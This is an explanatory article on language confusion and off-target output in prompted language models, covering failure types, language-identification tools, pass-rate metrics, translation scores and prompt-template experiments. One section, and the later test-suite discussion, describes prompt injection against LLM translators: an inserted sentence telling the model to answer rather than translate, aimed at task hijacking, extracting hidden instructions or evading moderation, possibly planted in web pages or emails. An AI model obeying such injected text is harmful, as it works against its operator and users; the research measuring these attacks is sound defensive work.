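# Off-target generation and prompt traps in prompted large language models: how models fail to produce the requested output language or format

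## What does it mean for a prompted model to go off target?

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. To use one for a task such as translation, a person writes a prompt for it to continue, usually an instruction or a half-completed form. The model may answer in the wrong language, mix languages, add material nobody asked for, or carry out a different task. Off-target output is text in a language other than the one the prompt requests or implies. A prompt trap is the unpredictable behaviour that can follow when the text the model should process itself contains instructions or the wording of a prompt.

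Zhang, Haddow and Birch (2023), in *Prompting Large Language Model for Machine Translation*, named both problems and showed two faulty translations by GLM-130B, a model trained on Chinese and English text. The first source text was a Chinese sentence about Tibetan antelopes that cited figures from a national park office. The English translation opened with "According to the", gave the office's full name in Chinese characters, and continued in English. The second was an English sentence about the British politician Dominic Raab and quarantine rules for Spain, followed by the words "Translate from English to Chinese:". Those words were part of the text to be translated, so a correct translation had to put them into Chinese too, but GLM-130B translated the sentence about Raab and left them in English.

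Zhang and colleagues classify the antelope error as copying and the Raab error as a prompt trap, and they use "off-target" only for translation into the wrong target language. The two errors look similar because each translation contains a stretch of untranslated text. Understanding why they are different problems requires knowing how a model receives a task and picks its words.

### From prompt to output

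A model reads and writes in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the step with the longer text. A multilingual model has one vocabulary for all its languages, so a Chinese token is always a candidate in an English sentence, though normally a very improbable one.

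Two settings, temperature and the nucleus sampling threshold, control how the software picks the next token. The software divides each token's raw score z by the temperature T and makes the token's probability proportional to e^(z/T), so a low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens and a high one spreads it out. Nucleus sampling then keeps only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p, and draws at random from that set.

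Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) give a toy example of how sampling can switch languages in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. After the words "the quick brown", the model's candidates, from highest to lowest score, are "fox", "dog", "cube", the Chinese word for fox, and "after". With a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 0.75, the first three words together hold about 73 percent of the probability. This is just below the threshold, so the Chinese word is also included and has a 16 percent chance of being selected. Halving the temperature brings the three English words above the threshold, which excludes the Chinese word. Lowering p to 0.7 also excludes it. Marchisio and colleagues call the position where a response first switches to an unwanted language the confusion point.

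The probabilities depend on the prompt. Developers rarely write a new prompt for each text. They use a prompt template, a fixed wording with a slot for the user's text. The template in the Raab example consisted of "English:", the text, and then "Chinese:". The model received all of this as one string, in which only the two labels marked where the text began and ended. The text contained a second request to translate, and nothing in the string identified that request as material for translation.

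A template can also include worked examples, which are pairs of source text and translation placed before the new text. Zero-shot prompting uses no examples, and few-shot prompting uses a few. GLM-130B made the Raab error with no examples and the antelope error with one.

GLM-130B was also a base model, meaning it was trained on large amounts of raw text, with no further training in following requests. A base model may well respond to a question with another question, because lists of questions are common in raw text. Instruction tuning is the further training that teaches a model to fulfil requests. Chat assistants are instruction-tuned, and their users tend to assume that a plainly worded request is enough.

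### Kinds of failure

Marchisio and colleagues classify wrong-language output by whether it affects a whole response, a line or a word. The 2023 translation study describes copying. *TransClean* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) has the fullest catalogue of text added to translations, and *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) gives a clear case of a model doing the wrong task. The table gives one example of each.

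| Failure | Requested | Produced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response in the wrong language | A Japanese article on the effects of rowing exercise | An article in English | Marchisio and colleagues |
| Line in the wrong language | A Chinese answer about everyday uses of oil | Chinese that turns into German partway through the point on cooking | Marchisio and colleagues |
| Word in the wrong language | Korean teaching material on digital citizenship | Korean with the English word "would" in mid-sentence | Marchisio and colleagues |
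| Source text copied | An English translation of the antelope sentence | English with the office's name in Chinese | Zhang and colleagues |
| Unrequested text added | A Chinese translation of a Korean sentence about three soldiers | The translation, then an explanation in English | Qian and Scherrer |
| Another task performed | An English translation of a question about films banned in Australia | A statement that Australia bans no films for being offensive | Sun and Miceli-Barone |

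Marchisio and colleagues introduced the term "language confusion" for off-target output in general text generation, noting that translation researchers already knew the problem as "off-target translation." Researchers still use different terms. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a study of features inside language models, uses "unexpected code-switching" for tokens in a language the response should not contain. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) uses "language confusion" for both a reply in the wrong language and a switch partway through.

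All of these definitions assume that there is a correct output language, but users often don't state it. Someone who writes to a chatbot in Arabic is implicitly asking for an answer in Arabic. Researchers call this monolingual generation. In cross-lingual generation, the user writes in one language and asks for the answer in another, as when an English request ends with "Reply in Turkish".

Copying overlaps with word-level confusion, but the stray text has a different origin. In the antelope translation, the model copied the Chinese characters from the source sentence. The Korean prompt about digital citizenship contained no English, so the model must have generated "would" as a likely next token.

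Models can also add unrequested text in the correct language. Qian and Scherrer use the term translation noise for anything in a model's output that is not part of the intended translation. Some of it is formatting, such as the label "Translation:" or a row of extra exclamation marks. Other noise adds content, such as a second version of the sentence or a note on the cultural background. The term also covers wrong-language output and irrelevant replies, so the same response can count as off-target output in one study and translation noise in another, which matters when comparing figures.

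Task drift, the last entry in the table, is easy to miss because the output can be fluent and in the correct language. A reader who saw only the sentence about Australian films would have no reason to suspect a failed translation. Marchisio and colleagues report the opposite mistake in the base version of Cohere's Command R, which often translated non-English instructions instead of carrying them out.

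A prompt trap has no row of its own because the input defines it. A model given text that contains an instruction may copy the instruction untranslated, as happened with the Raab sentence, or obey it and drift to another task.

### Errors and ordinary code-switching

People often mix languages, and this should not be counted as a malfunction. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) defines code-switching as a shift from one language to another within a single utterance, and notes that some authors call it "code-mixing". *A Survey of Code-switching* (Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues, 2023) quotes a bilingual child describing her teacher: "Echte Name-si Christa" ("her real name is Christa"). The child adds a Turkish possessive ending to a German noun, which takes a working command of both grammars. Using one Spanish word in an English sentence, as in "This is a good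 baile!" (a good dance party), requires much less knowledge of either grammar, and linguists analyse most such single words as borrowings.

Speakers may also switch languages to quote somebody, catch a listener's attention, soften a remark or signal membership of a group. Doğruöz and colleagues cite work showing that Czech–English bilinguals, when speaking Czech, switch to English for words that carry a lot of information. The English "would" in the Korean lesson served no such purpose. Marchisio and colleagues chose the word "confusion" to distinguish erroneous switching from natural switching.

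The difference is hard to apply to a model's output because a good answer may contain two languages. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists cases in which a ban on mixing languages would do harm. A Chinese speaker who asks for a computer program needs code with English keywords, a language lesson has to quote the language it teaches, and names like Python or iPhone stay in Latin letters almost everywhere. A second language is therefore an error only if the user would not have wanted it there.

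Even people sometimes have to infer which language a user wants. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, examined logged chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English and found that users seldom named the language they wanted in the reply. The task usually made it clear. Someone who pastes in an English draft and asks in Korean for corrections expects corrected English, while someone who asks in Korean what an English passage means expects a Korean answer. A reply to the first request may even open with a Korean remark before the English text, and no one would mind.

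When a single sentence mixes languages, Oh and colleagues take the expected language to be the matrix language, the one that supplies the grammatical frame. This works well for an English question with two Korean nouns, but it is less reliable as a general rule. Doğruöz and colleagues point out that linguists dispute the concept and cannot always say which language is the matrix. For heavily mixed input there may be no single correct answer, and a benchmark that accepts only one will record some reasonable replies as failures.

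### Why the failures matter

Off-target output most obviously harms the user. A reply in a language they cannot read is useless to them, however accurate it is, and even a few foreign characters can obscure the most important word. Oh and colleagues asked native speakers of English and Korean to grade wrong-language replies as trivial, uncomfortable or critical, where "critical" meant that they would reject the reply and ask again, specifying the language. The annotators mostly chose "uncomfortable" or "critical".

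Even a harmless-looking addition can cause problems when another program processes the output. Qian and Scherrer explain that software for scoring translations is built on the assumption that the output contains only the translation, so a polite introductory sentence distorts the score. If a subtitling program passed the output straight to the screen, the same sentence would appear in the subtitles.

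The risk grows when models operate other software, which they do by filling in the fields of an API, the set of formal commands that one program accepts from another. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a food order in Spanish for which the model chose the correct ordering command but filled in its values in English, and the ordering system failed. Because the values had the right meaning, Chauhan and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of error and object to evaluations that group it with all other faulty commands.

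A model can also go off target by keeping the user's language. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes models that copy Chinese or Hindi values from the user's request into fields that should be in English. The correct language here depends on the system that receives the output, and it may differ from the user's. *BabelArena* (2026), a test of multilingual tool use, labels tool-use language failures separately from wrong-language replies and unwanted language mixing.

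These problems affect some users more than others. Marchisio and colleagues note that people who use language models in languages other than English already face slower responses, higher prices and weaker performance. Language confusion is a further disadvantage. When a model slips back into English, a Korean speaker has to repeat the request, add an instruction about language, or read the answer in a second language, while an English speaker is unaffected.

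Some people will provoke these failures deliberately. Zhang, Haddow and Birch warned in 2023 that users might attack a prompted translator by manipulating the format of its input. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input to make it depart from its operator's instructions, and in a translator it amounts to a deliberate prompt trap. According to Sun and Miceli-Barone, an attacker's possible goals include getting the model to do a different job, extracting secrets from the operator's hidden instructions, and evading content moderation. Their test attack put a single sentence before a question, telling the model to answer the question instead of translating it. The attacker does not have to be the person using the translator, because a sentence like that could be placed in a web page or an email that somebody else later asks the model to translate.

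## How is off-target output detected and counted?

Researchers rely on language identification software, which automatically classifies the language of a text, to detect off-target output. A bilingual reader can recognise a reply in the wrong language at once, but an evaluation may involve thousands of replies in fifteen languages. Most published rates of off-target output depend on this software, so its mistakes affect those rates.

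### Language identification

The usual tool is fastText, a text classifier that *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) introduced. Its ready-made language identifier covers 176 languages and was trained mainly on Wikipedia, according to *DIVERS-Bench* (2025). Two newer identifiers, OpenLID and GlotLID, use the same design with different training data, and GlotLID covers more than 2,000 languages.

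The program splits a text into words and the words into n-grams, which are short runs of characters such as "sch" or "tion". In training it learns a vector (a list of numbers) for every n-gram and every frequent word. To classify a text, it averages the vectors of all the words into one vector v and compares v with a vector b for each language:

P(language i) = e^(bᵢ · v) / Σⱼ e^(bⱼ · v)

The product bᵢ · v is large when the text contains letter sequences typical of language i, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software reports the language with the highest probability. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) points out that the scores of the individual words add up because v is an average. In a fifty-word Korean line, one English word such as "would" contributes only one fiftieth of the average, so the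 label stays Korean.

Automatic language identification works well on ordinary sentences. In *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the fastText identifier correctly labelled 95 to 96 percent of the sentences in four benchmarks. Errors are more common in some kinds of text.

The language of short text is hard to identify because a line of three or four words contains few n-grams, and many of them occur in several languages. For this reason, Marchisio and colleagues apply fastText only to lines of more than four words, so a short English heading in a Turkish answer goes unchecked.

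Closely related languages are even harder to tell apart, because some sentences are valid in both. "Je to obrovský problém" means "It is a huge problem" in Czech and in Slovak. Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, collected 655 sentences that annotators had accepted as valid in both languages and tested several single-label identifiers on them. OpenLID labeled 91 percent of them as Czech, while fastText labeled 62 percent as Slovak. GlotLID labeled 97 percent of sentences valid in both Portuguese and Galician as Portuguese, so an evaluator using it would reject nearly all such sentences in a Galician reply.

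Some evaluators accept several language labels as correct instead of one. When the target language is Indonesian, *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) also accepts standard Malay and several of its varieties. Marchisio and colleagues do not, which may be why Indonesian is one of the lowest-scoring languages in their monolingual results, even for models that score close to 100 percent elsewhere.

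Identifiers also depend heavily on script. When Tichý and Libovický converted Russian, Bulgarian, Macedonian and Serbian text into Latin letters, fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID all scored zero. Many people type their language in Latin letters on a phone, and these identifiers cannot tell whether a chatbot's reply in Latin letters is in the right language.

A single label cannot describe text that mixes languages, so Hong and colleagues trained a model that labels each token separately. On mixed sentences from eleven language pairs, it labelled 93 percent of tokens correctly, compared with 72 percent for the best earlier tool. This approach could eventually replace the cruder word checks that most studies use. So far, the tests on mixed text include few languages with non-Latin scripts. They cover Chinese but not Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean or Russian.

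Even a perfect word-by-word identifier would raise false alarms over names, acronyms and loanwords. *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026), a study of speech transcription, found apparent language errors in the reference transcripts, partly because of words like "Kindergarten" and "Versace". Checking for foreign characters instead of foreign words removed nearly all of these false alarms. But a character check also accepts "hello" as a German transcript, because German and English share those letters.

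### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues designed their Language Confusion Benchmark with these limits in mind. It covers nine Latin-script languages (English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese and Indonesian) and six in other scripts (Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian). The monolingual part has 2,600 prompts. The cross-lingual part has 4,500 English prompts, each asking for an answer in one of the other fourteen languages.

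| Part | Source | Prompts | Origin | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | Aya | 500 | Written by people | 9 |
| Monolingual | Dolly | 500 | Machine-translated, then corrected by fluent speakers | 10 |
| Monolingual | Okapi | 1,200 | Generated and translated by machine | 13 |
| Monolingual | Native prompts | 400 | Written for the benchmark in Spanish, French, Japanese and Korean | 19 |
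| Cross-lingual | Okapi | 1,500 | Generated by machine | 15 |
| Cross-lingual | ShareGPT | 1,500 | Taken from users' conversations with ChatGPT | 18 |
| Cross-lingual | Complex prompts | 1,500 | Written for the benchmark | 159 |

To make the cross-lingual prompts, the team added an instruction such as "Respond in French" to the beginning or end of an English prompt, or named the language in the request itself, as in "Generate an essay in Korean".

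They then removed prompts that would have confused the detectors. They dropped questions answerable in a word or phrase, multiple-choice questions, requests for lists, and anything that called for code, equations or a data format such as HTML. They also dropped questions about American presidents, national parks and brands, because a correct answer in Arabic or Japanese might well contain English names. The filtering makes the scores more trustworthy but excludes many everyday uses of a chatbot, so a high score on the benchmark is no evidence about one-line answers or programming help.

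Each model produces at most 100 tokens per prompt, with a temperature of 0.3 and a nucleus threshold of 0.75. One prompt asks for an essay of at least 500 words in Korean, so the benchmark examines only the essay's opening. The limit also favors models that split text into smaller tokens. A model that splits Hindi this way writes fewer Hindi words in 100 tokens, so it has fewer chances to use the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that models that stop early may have the same advantage.

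### Pass rates for lines and words

The scoring software splits each response at its line breaks and runs fastText on every line that is long enough. If R is the set of all responses and E_L is the set of responses with at least one line in the wrong language, the line-level pass rate is:

LPR = |R \ E_L| / |R|

The backslash means "without", and the vertical bars count the members of a set. A response with one line out of ten in the wrong language fails, just like a response entirely in the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues chose this strict rule because a single lapse can make an answer hard to understand. The rule has a large effect on the figures. Llama 3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, had a cross-lingual LPR of 30 percent, although 53 percent of its individual lines were in the right language.

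For single words, Marchisio and colleagues rejected both fastText and language models as judges, since neither was accurate enough. They use two simple rules instead. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese responses, the software looks for words from an English dictionary, leaving out capitalised entries because those are often names or acronyms. In languages with a Latin script, it looks for any character from outside that script. With E_W as the set of responses that fail this check, the word-level pass rate is:

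WPR = |(R \ E_L) \ E_W| / |R \ E_L|

These rules detect "would" in a Korean lesson or a Chinese character in a Spanish one, but they miss an English word in a French answer. They detect a French word in a Russian answer only if English has the same word.

WPR leaves out responses that have already failed at line level, because nearly all of them would fail again at word level and the two kinds of error would be impossible to separate. The language confusion pass rate (LCPR) combines the two figures as a harmonic mean, a type of average that stays close to the lower value:

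LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

Suppose a model answers 100 Korean prompts. Twenty responses contain at least one English line, so LPR is 80 percent. Of the other 80, eight contain a stray English word, so WPR is 72/80, or 90 percent. LCPR is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 / 1.7, or about 85 percent. This is higher than the share of fully correct responses, which is LPR × WPR, or 72 percent.

WPR can be very misleading on its own. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in flawless Arabic. Its LPR is 1 percent. WPR excludes the 99 English responses, so it is 1/1, or 100 percent. LCPR is about 2 percent, which gives a fair picture of the model. Llama 2 70B Instruct had very similar results in Arabic, with an LPR of 0.3 percent, a WPR of 100 percent and an LCPR of 0.7 percent.

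Later papers use the same abbreviations with different definitions. *TLPO* (2026) presents its WPR as consistent with the original, but computes it as the share of all generated words that use only the target language's characters. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) defines WPR as the share of tokens that are Korean, and LPR as the share of sentences in which at least 90 percent of tokens belong to the target language. If each of 100 Korean responses has 200 words, exactly one of which is English, WPR is 0 percent by the original definition and 99.5 percent by *TLPO*'s. *TLPO* also reports a response pass rate, which would be 0 percent in this example.

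Oh and colleagues use a more lenient test because their users mix Korean and English. They identify the language of each sentence and take the majority, so a retained English term does not make a response fail. When the instruction and the text to be edited are in different languages, they have GPT-4o separate the requested text from remarks such as "Here is the revised draft:". They then test only the requested text. They checked 652 of these cases by hand and found five errors. This test suits their question better than the stricter LPR would, but results from the two should not appear in the same ranking.

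### Measuring how confused a response is

Pass rates do not record how many unwanted languages appear, or how much of each. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, proposed a measure that does, called language confusion entropy. Software first labels every line or word of the output, which gives each language x a share p(x). The languages fall into an expected set X₁ and an unexpected set X₂, and the entropy is:

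H = − Σ (1 − p(x)) log p(x), over X₁, − Σ p(x) log p(x), over X₂

A German answer to a German prompt has p = 1 for German and an entropy of 0. If 10 percent of the lines are French, the entropy is about 0.24 (with natural logarithms). If those 10 percent are half French and half Spanish, it rises to 0.31, and if 40 percent of the lines are French, it is 0.57. LPR would count all three mixed-language answers as failures.

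The formula doesn't give a well-defined score when a model fails completely. If German was requested and every line is French, the French term is −1 × log 1, which is zero, but the German term contains the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The result therefore depends on how the software treats absent languages. For cross-lingual prompts, Chen and colleagues also count the language of the instruction as expected, so if the instruction is in English, English does not count as unexpected in an answer that should have been in German. They recommend using the entropy alongside pass rates.

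Line-level entropy and LPR mostly agree. Across models and languages, their rank correlation was −0.83, so outputs with higher entropy generally had lower pass rates. Word-level entropy and WPR were less strongly correlated, at −0.50. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the original word check, which looks only for English in text written in non-Latin scripts. Their word-level figures also have a weakness, because they require software to identify the language of single words.

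Their main finding came from comparing which languages models mix up with several measures of similarity between languages. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ. A measure based on colexification, the use of one word for several meanings, matched most closely, with an average divergence of 0.15. By this measure, two languages are similar if they tend to group the same meanings under one word. Measures based on grammar and sound gave roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and family relationship gave 12.8.

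The last figure probably exaggerates the contrast. Unrelated languages have little or no family similarity, and the algorithm replaces a similarity of zero with one ten-billionth, which produces a huge divergence wherever a model confuses two unrelated languages. A more basic problem is that identification software makes most of its mistakes between similar languages, so some of the apparent confusion between them may come from the software and not from the model.

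An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some independent support. They trained models to reconstruct texts from embeddings, the numerical representations that search systems store. Models trained on two languages from the same family or with the same script confused languages more than models trained on dissimilar pairs. However, they measured this confusion with the same identification tools, so the finding is plausible but not certain.

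### Why translation scores miss wrong-language output

Translation researchers usually report a quality score, but whether off-target output lowers it depends on which score they use. BLEU, the oldest of the common ones, counts the words and short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation made in advance. A translation in the wrong language shares almost none, particularly if the script is different, so BLEU falls close to zero.

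COMET is a neural network built on a multilingual language model and trained to predict the ratings people give to translations. It takes the source sentence, the translation and usually a reference, and outputs a score that is normally between 0 and 1. Its scores match human judgement much better than BLEU scores do, but it has no check that the translation is in the requested language.

Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, measured how COMET scores output in the wrong language, using a commercial translator. Its Ukrainian translations of English sentences scored 0.832. Substituting its Russian translations of the same sentences lowered the score only to 0.807. Chinese translations scored 0.540, and random but fluent Ukrainian sentences scored 0.472. A translator that gave Russian for one sentence in ten would therefore lose only about 0.0025 on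 its average, too little to notice. The version of COMET that works without a reference is less able to detect the wrong language, because its input contains no sentence that is certain to be in the requested language.

Other measures of meaning have the same weakness. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) examined requests for Indian languages written in Latin letters. Some models copied the English text, and the copies scored a perfect 1.000 on a widely used similarity measure. Answers with whole paragraphs in the native script, which the user had not asked for, still scored 0.80 to 0.84. Native speakers rejected both kinds of answer. *Remedy-R* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that learned translation metrics can fail when the output is a copy of the source.

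Zouhar and colleagues recommend running language identification first, setting the score of every wrong-language translation to zero, and then averaging. They also advise checking the result against a score like BLEU. Schmidtová and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, report the share of on-target outputs separately, alongside COMET. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) adjusts its quality scores using language identification and suggests building identification into future metrics. That is sensible, though the adjusted score can be no more reliable than the identifier. One hard case in *Omnilingual MT* is translation into Egyptian Arabic, where models often produce Modern Standard Arabic. Human raters penalize this, but no automatic metric reflects the penalty.

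### Question-mark accuracy

Language identification cannot detect task drift when the output is in the requested language, and BLEU can score an answer to the question higher than a correct translation of it. In Sun and Miceli-Barone, the reference translation of the question about banned films is "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" A correct translation that used "films" and "offensiveness" scored 23. The reply "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive" scored 39 because it repeated a long run of words from the reference.

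In their prompt injection experiments, Sun and Miceli-Barone had to distinguish translations from answers. All their source texts were questions, so every correct translation should end in a question mark. They measured the share of outputs that did, called it question-mark accuracy, and treated all other outputs as answers or irrelevant text.

The test takes little compute and works in many languages, but a model can pass it without translating anything. Llama 2, when translating out of English without examples, had high question-mark accuracy but a BLEU score below 10. Sun and Miceli-Barone read the outputs and found that the model was repeating the English question. An answer that ends with an offer such as "Would you like to know more?" would also pass. A correct translation followed by an explanatory note would fail, although the fault is unrequested text, which researchers count separately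 with a translation noise rate. The test also works only when the source text is a question.

The same researchers soon added further checks in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024). They use OpenLID to verify the language and a version of GPT-4 to classify each output as a translation, an answer or something else. They also compare each output's BLEU score against the reference translation with its score against a set of reference answers, and count a success when the translation score is higher. On questions with no attack, 94 percent of outputs ended in a question mark and GPT-4 classified 85 percent as translations, but only 66 percent passed the BLEU comparison. Under one type of attack, 82 percent still ended in a question mark, but GPT-4 classified only 41 percent as translations.

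## When does a translation prompt produce the wrong language?

Translation software produced text in the wrong language years before anyone prompted a language model. In the mid-2010s, developers began training single neural networks to translate among many languages. In these networks, an encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder produces the translation from them. To request German, the software puts a tag meaning "into German" in front of the source sentence. The tag specifies the output language, as "Chinese:" does in a prompt template, but the networks sometimes produced a different language.

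The problem arose with language pairs missing from the training data. Developers hoped that a network trained on French–English and English–German text could also translate French directly into German, which translation researchers call zero-shot translation. "Zero-shot" here means that the training data has no examples of the language pair, whereas in zero-shot prompting it means that the prompt has no examples.

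*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a network trained on data that paired English with Belarusian, Russian and Ukrainian. The network also translated between Russian and the other two languages, with fairly high BLEU scores in all but one direction. But these three languages are closely related, and later networks that covered many more languages had serious problems.

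Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, give two examples of a network failing to translate French sentences into German. It returned one sentence in French, unchanged, and began the other "Les Member States have been consultedés", which is mostly English with some French. Their dataset had 55 million sentence pairs in 100 languages, but every pair included English, which left 9,702 translation directions with no training data. They considered this gap the cause of the problem. Their results support this explanation, because deeper networks with language-specific components translated better overall but still produced output in the wrong language.

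Their remedy, random online backtranslation, creates the missing data during training. Suppose the data includes a German sentence with its English translation. The network translates the German sentence into another language chosen at random, such as French, and is then trained to turn the French back into the original German. This gives it practice translating French into German, with a genuine German sentence as the target even if the French is poor. The method roughly halved the share of off-target translations and raised zero-shot BLEU by about 10 points, but lowered scores for translation out of English by about half a BLEU point.

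### Why networks ignored the tag

In *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained a network to translate between English and ten other languages, then tested it on the 90 directions that did not involve English. On average, 29 percent of the translations were in the wrong language, and from Turkish to Gujarati the figure was 95 percent. Of the off-target translations, 77 percent were in English and 15 percent were copies of the source.

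A shortage of training data explains only part of this. The rate was highest, at 50 percent, between two languages with little data. But it was 27 percent between two languages with plenty of data, such as French and German, and only 21 to 23 percent when one language had plenty of data and the other had little.

To find another cause, Chen, Ma and colleagues plotted the encoder's output for the same French sentences with different target tags. The vectors for Turkish and Romanian formed separate clusters, but those for most other languages were mixed with the vectors for English, so the decoder had little information about which language to produce. English was by far the most common target language in training, so the decoder was likely to produce English whenever the tag had little effect.

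They suspected that the shared vocabulary weakened the tag's effect. Many tokens occur in several languages, so a network can learn to produce them without learning which language it is writing. They measured this overlap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the token frequencies of two languages. Pairs with more overlap, and so lower divergence, had higher off-target rates, with an average correlation of −0.77 between divergence and off-target rate.

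The researchers then changed the vocabulary to test whether the overlap was a cause. Giving each language its own tokens in the decoder cut the off-target rate from 29 to 5 percent, but increased the network from 308 million to 515 million parameters. When they separated the encoder's tokens as well, the rate jumped to 84 percent. They attribute this to the network learning a false rule from its training data, that everything not in English had to be translated into English. With separate tokens, it could easily recognise the source language and ignore the tag. A version of the method that splits only the tokens languages share most often had an off-target rate of 8 percent, with no increase in vocabulary size.

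### Six templates for GLM-130B

A prompted language model has no such tag, so it has to infer the target language from ordinary words. In 2023 it was unclear which words worked best. Zhang, Haddow and Birch tested this with GLM-130B, the base model that made the antelope and Raab errors. They tried six templates, each in English, German and Chinese, with and without a line break after the source text. The test set had 100 sentences for each of the six translation directions between the three languages.

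The table gives the average COMET scores for the English templates, filled in here for German-to-English translation. Scores from this older version of COMET can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and can be negative.

| Template | No line break | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| German: (text) English: | 38.78 | 31.17 |
| German: (text) Translate to English: | 20.81 | 16.69 |
| German: (text) Translate from German to English: | −27.14 | −6.88 |
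| (text) Translate to English: | −87.63 | −68.75 |
| (text) English: | −88.62 | −85.35 |
| (text) Translate from German to English: | −113.80 | −89.16 |

The three templates that name the source language before the text did much better than the three that don't. The same was true of the German and Chinese templates, with or without the line break. The label probably helps because it marks where the text begins and suggests that a second version will follow. Spelling out the request did not help, and the template with the fullest instruction and no label scored lowest. This makes sense for a base model, since it hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

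The scores behind these averages differ widely by translation direction. The lowest-scoring English template scored 26.1 BLEU from German to English, but 0.0 from English to German and 0.2 from English to Chinese. Wrong-language output and empty output both score close to zero, and Zhang, Haddow and Birch found both when they read the model's translations. The problem was most frequent in translations into Chinese, where the model often mixed traditional characters with garbled text, whereas the reference translations used simplified characters. Even the best template did not prevent the prompt trap in the Raab sentence.

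The language of the template also mattered, and writing it in the target language helped only when the model knew that language well. With the simplest template, switching from English to Chinese wording raised the COMET score for German-to-Chinese translation from 4 to 45, and for English-to-Chinese from 36 to 54. The Chinese wording lowered scores in the other directions, with Chinese-to-German falling from 16 to −75. A German template lowered the English-to-German score from 42 to 5, probably because GLM-130B had seen little German in training.

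### Worked examples and translation through English

Adding examples to the prompt raised the average COMET score from 34 with no examples to 48 with one randomly chosen example and 51 with five, on the full test set of about 1,000 sentences per direction. Almost all of the improvement came from translation into Chinese. German-to-English translation, which already worked, barely changed.

Zhang, Haddow and Birch also tried pivoting, in which the model translates the source into English and then the English into the target language. The table compares the COMET scores for the two directions that did not involve English.

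| Direction | Direct, no example | Through English, no example | Direct, one example | Through English, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to Chinese | 2.80 | 19.23 | 47.23 | 48.25 |
| Chinese to German | 10.05 | 19.53 | 11.75 | 25.31 |

For German to Chinese, adding one example to the prompt helped far more than pivoting, probably because the example showed the model which kind of Chinese to write. Once the prompt had an example, pivoting added almost nothing. For Chinese to German, an example made little difference, but pivoting more than doubled the score. GLM-130B seems to have been weak at translating this pair directly, and pivoting avoided that weakness but required a second translation. Zhang, Haddow and Birch argue that the model's ability to connect languages centred on English, although it had trained on equal amounts of English and Chinese.

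Examples could also do harm. In many of the smaller tests, one example gave worse results than none, and a good set of five could beat a set of ten or twenty. Quality also fell when the researchers paired source sentences with unrelated sentences in the target language, and it fell further as they added more of these pairs.

However, an example did not have to match the task's translation direction to help. Reversed examples, such as a German-to-English example before an English-to-German task, raised the COMET score by about 12 points on average over using none. Examples that shared only the target language with the task added about 10 points. So an example shows the model that the task is translation, as well as which language to write in.

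These results all come from a compressed version of one base model, GLM-130B, tested in three languages. The model is long out of date, and its exact scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

### LLaMA-2-13B and the Russian prompt

Later in 2023, a reasonable prompt failed completely with another base model, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked it to translate a sentence about plugging in an e-reader's charger from English to Russian. After the label "Russian:", the model wrote in English that it was voting to close the question as off-topic because it was not about programming. Such comments are common on question-and-answer sites for programmers, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the model picked this one up in training. The output is in the wrong language and is also a case of task drift.

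The model's BLEU scores for translation from English were 0.6 for Russian, 0.9 for Czech, 2.4 for Icelandic, 13.7 for German and 30.0 for Chinese. Translating into English, it scored 36.5 from Russian and 40.0 from Czech. It could evidently read both languages, but the prompt did not get it to write in them.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies that required no further training. They either wrote the whole template in the target language or kept the English template and added worked examples.

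| Prompt | Czech | Russian | Icelandic | Average of five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English template, no examples | 0.87 | 0.59 | 2.36 | 9.50 |
| Template in the target language | 20.80 | 22.66 | 2.05 | 20.65 |
| English template, one example | 20.77 | 22.32 | 2.78 | 20.66 |
| English template, five examples | 20.89 | 23.26 | 2.78 | 21.05 |

The figures are BLEU scores for translation from English. For Czech and Russian, a single example worked about as well as a translated template, and four more examples added little. The Czech and Russian templates succeeded where GLM-130B's German ones failed, probably because LLaMA-2 had learned Czech and Russian well enough to follow the instruction. LLaMA-2 also had more room to improve, since its English template had almost completely failed.

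These results also show COMET's weakness with wrong-language output. With the English template, the Czech output scored 69 out of 100 on COMET, despite a BLEU score below 1. The Czech template raised the COMET score only to 82.

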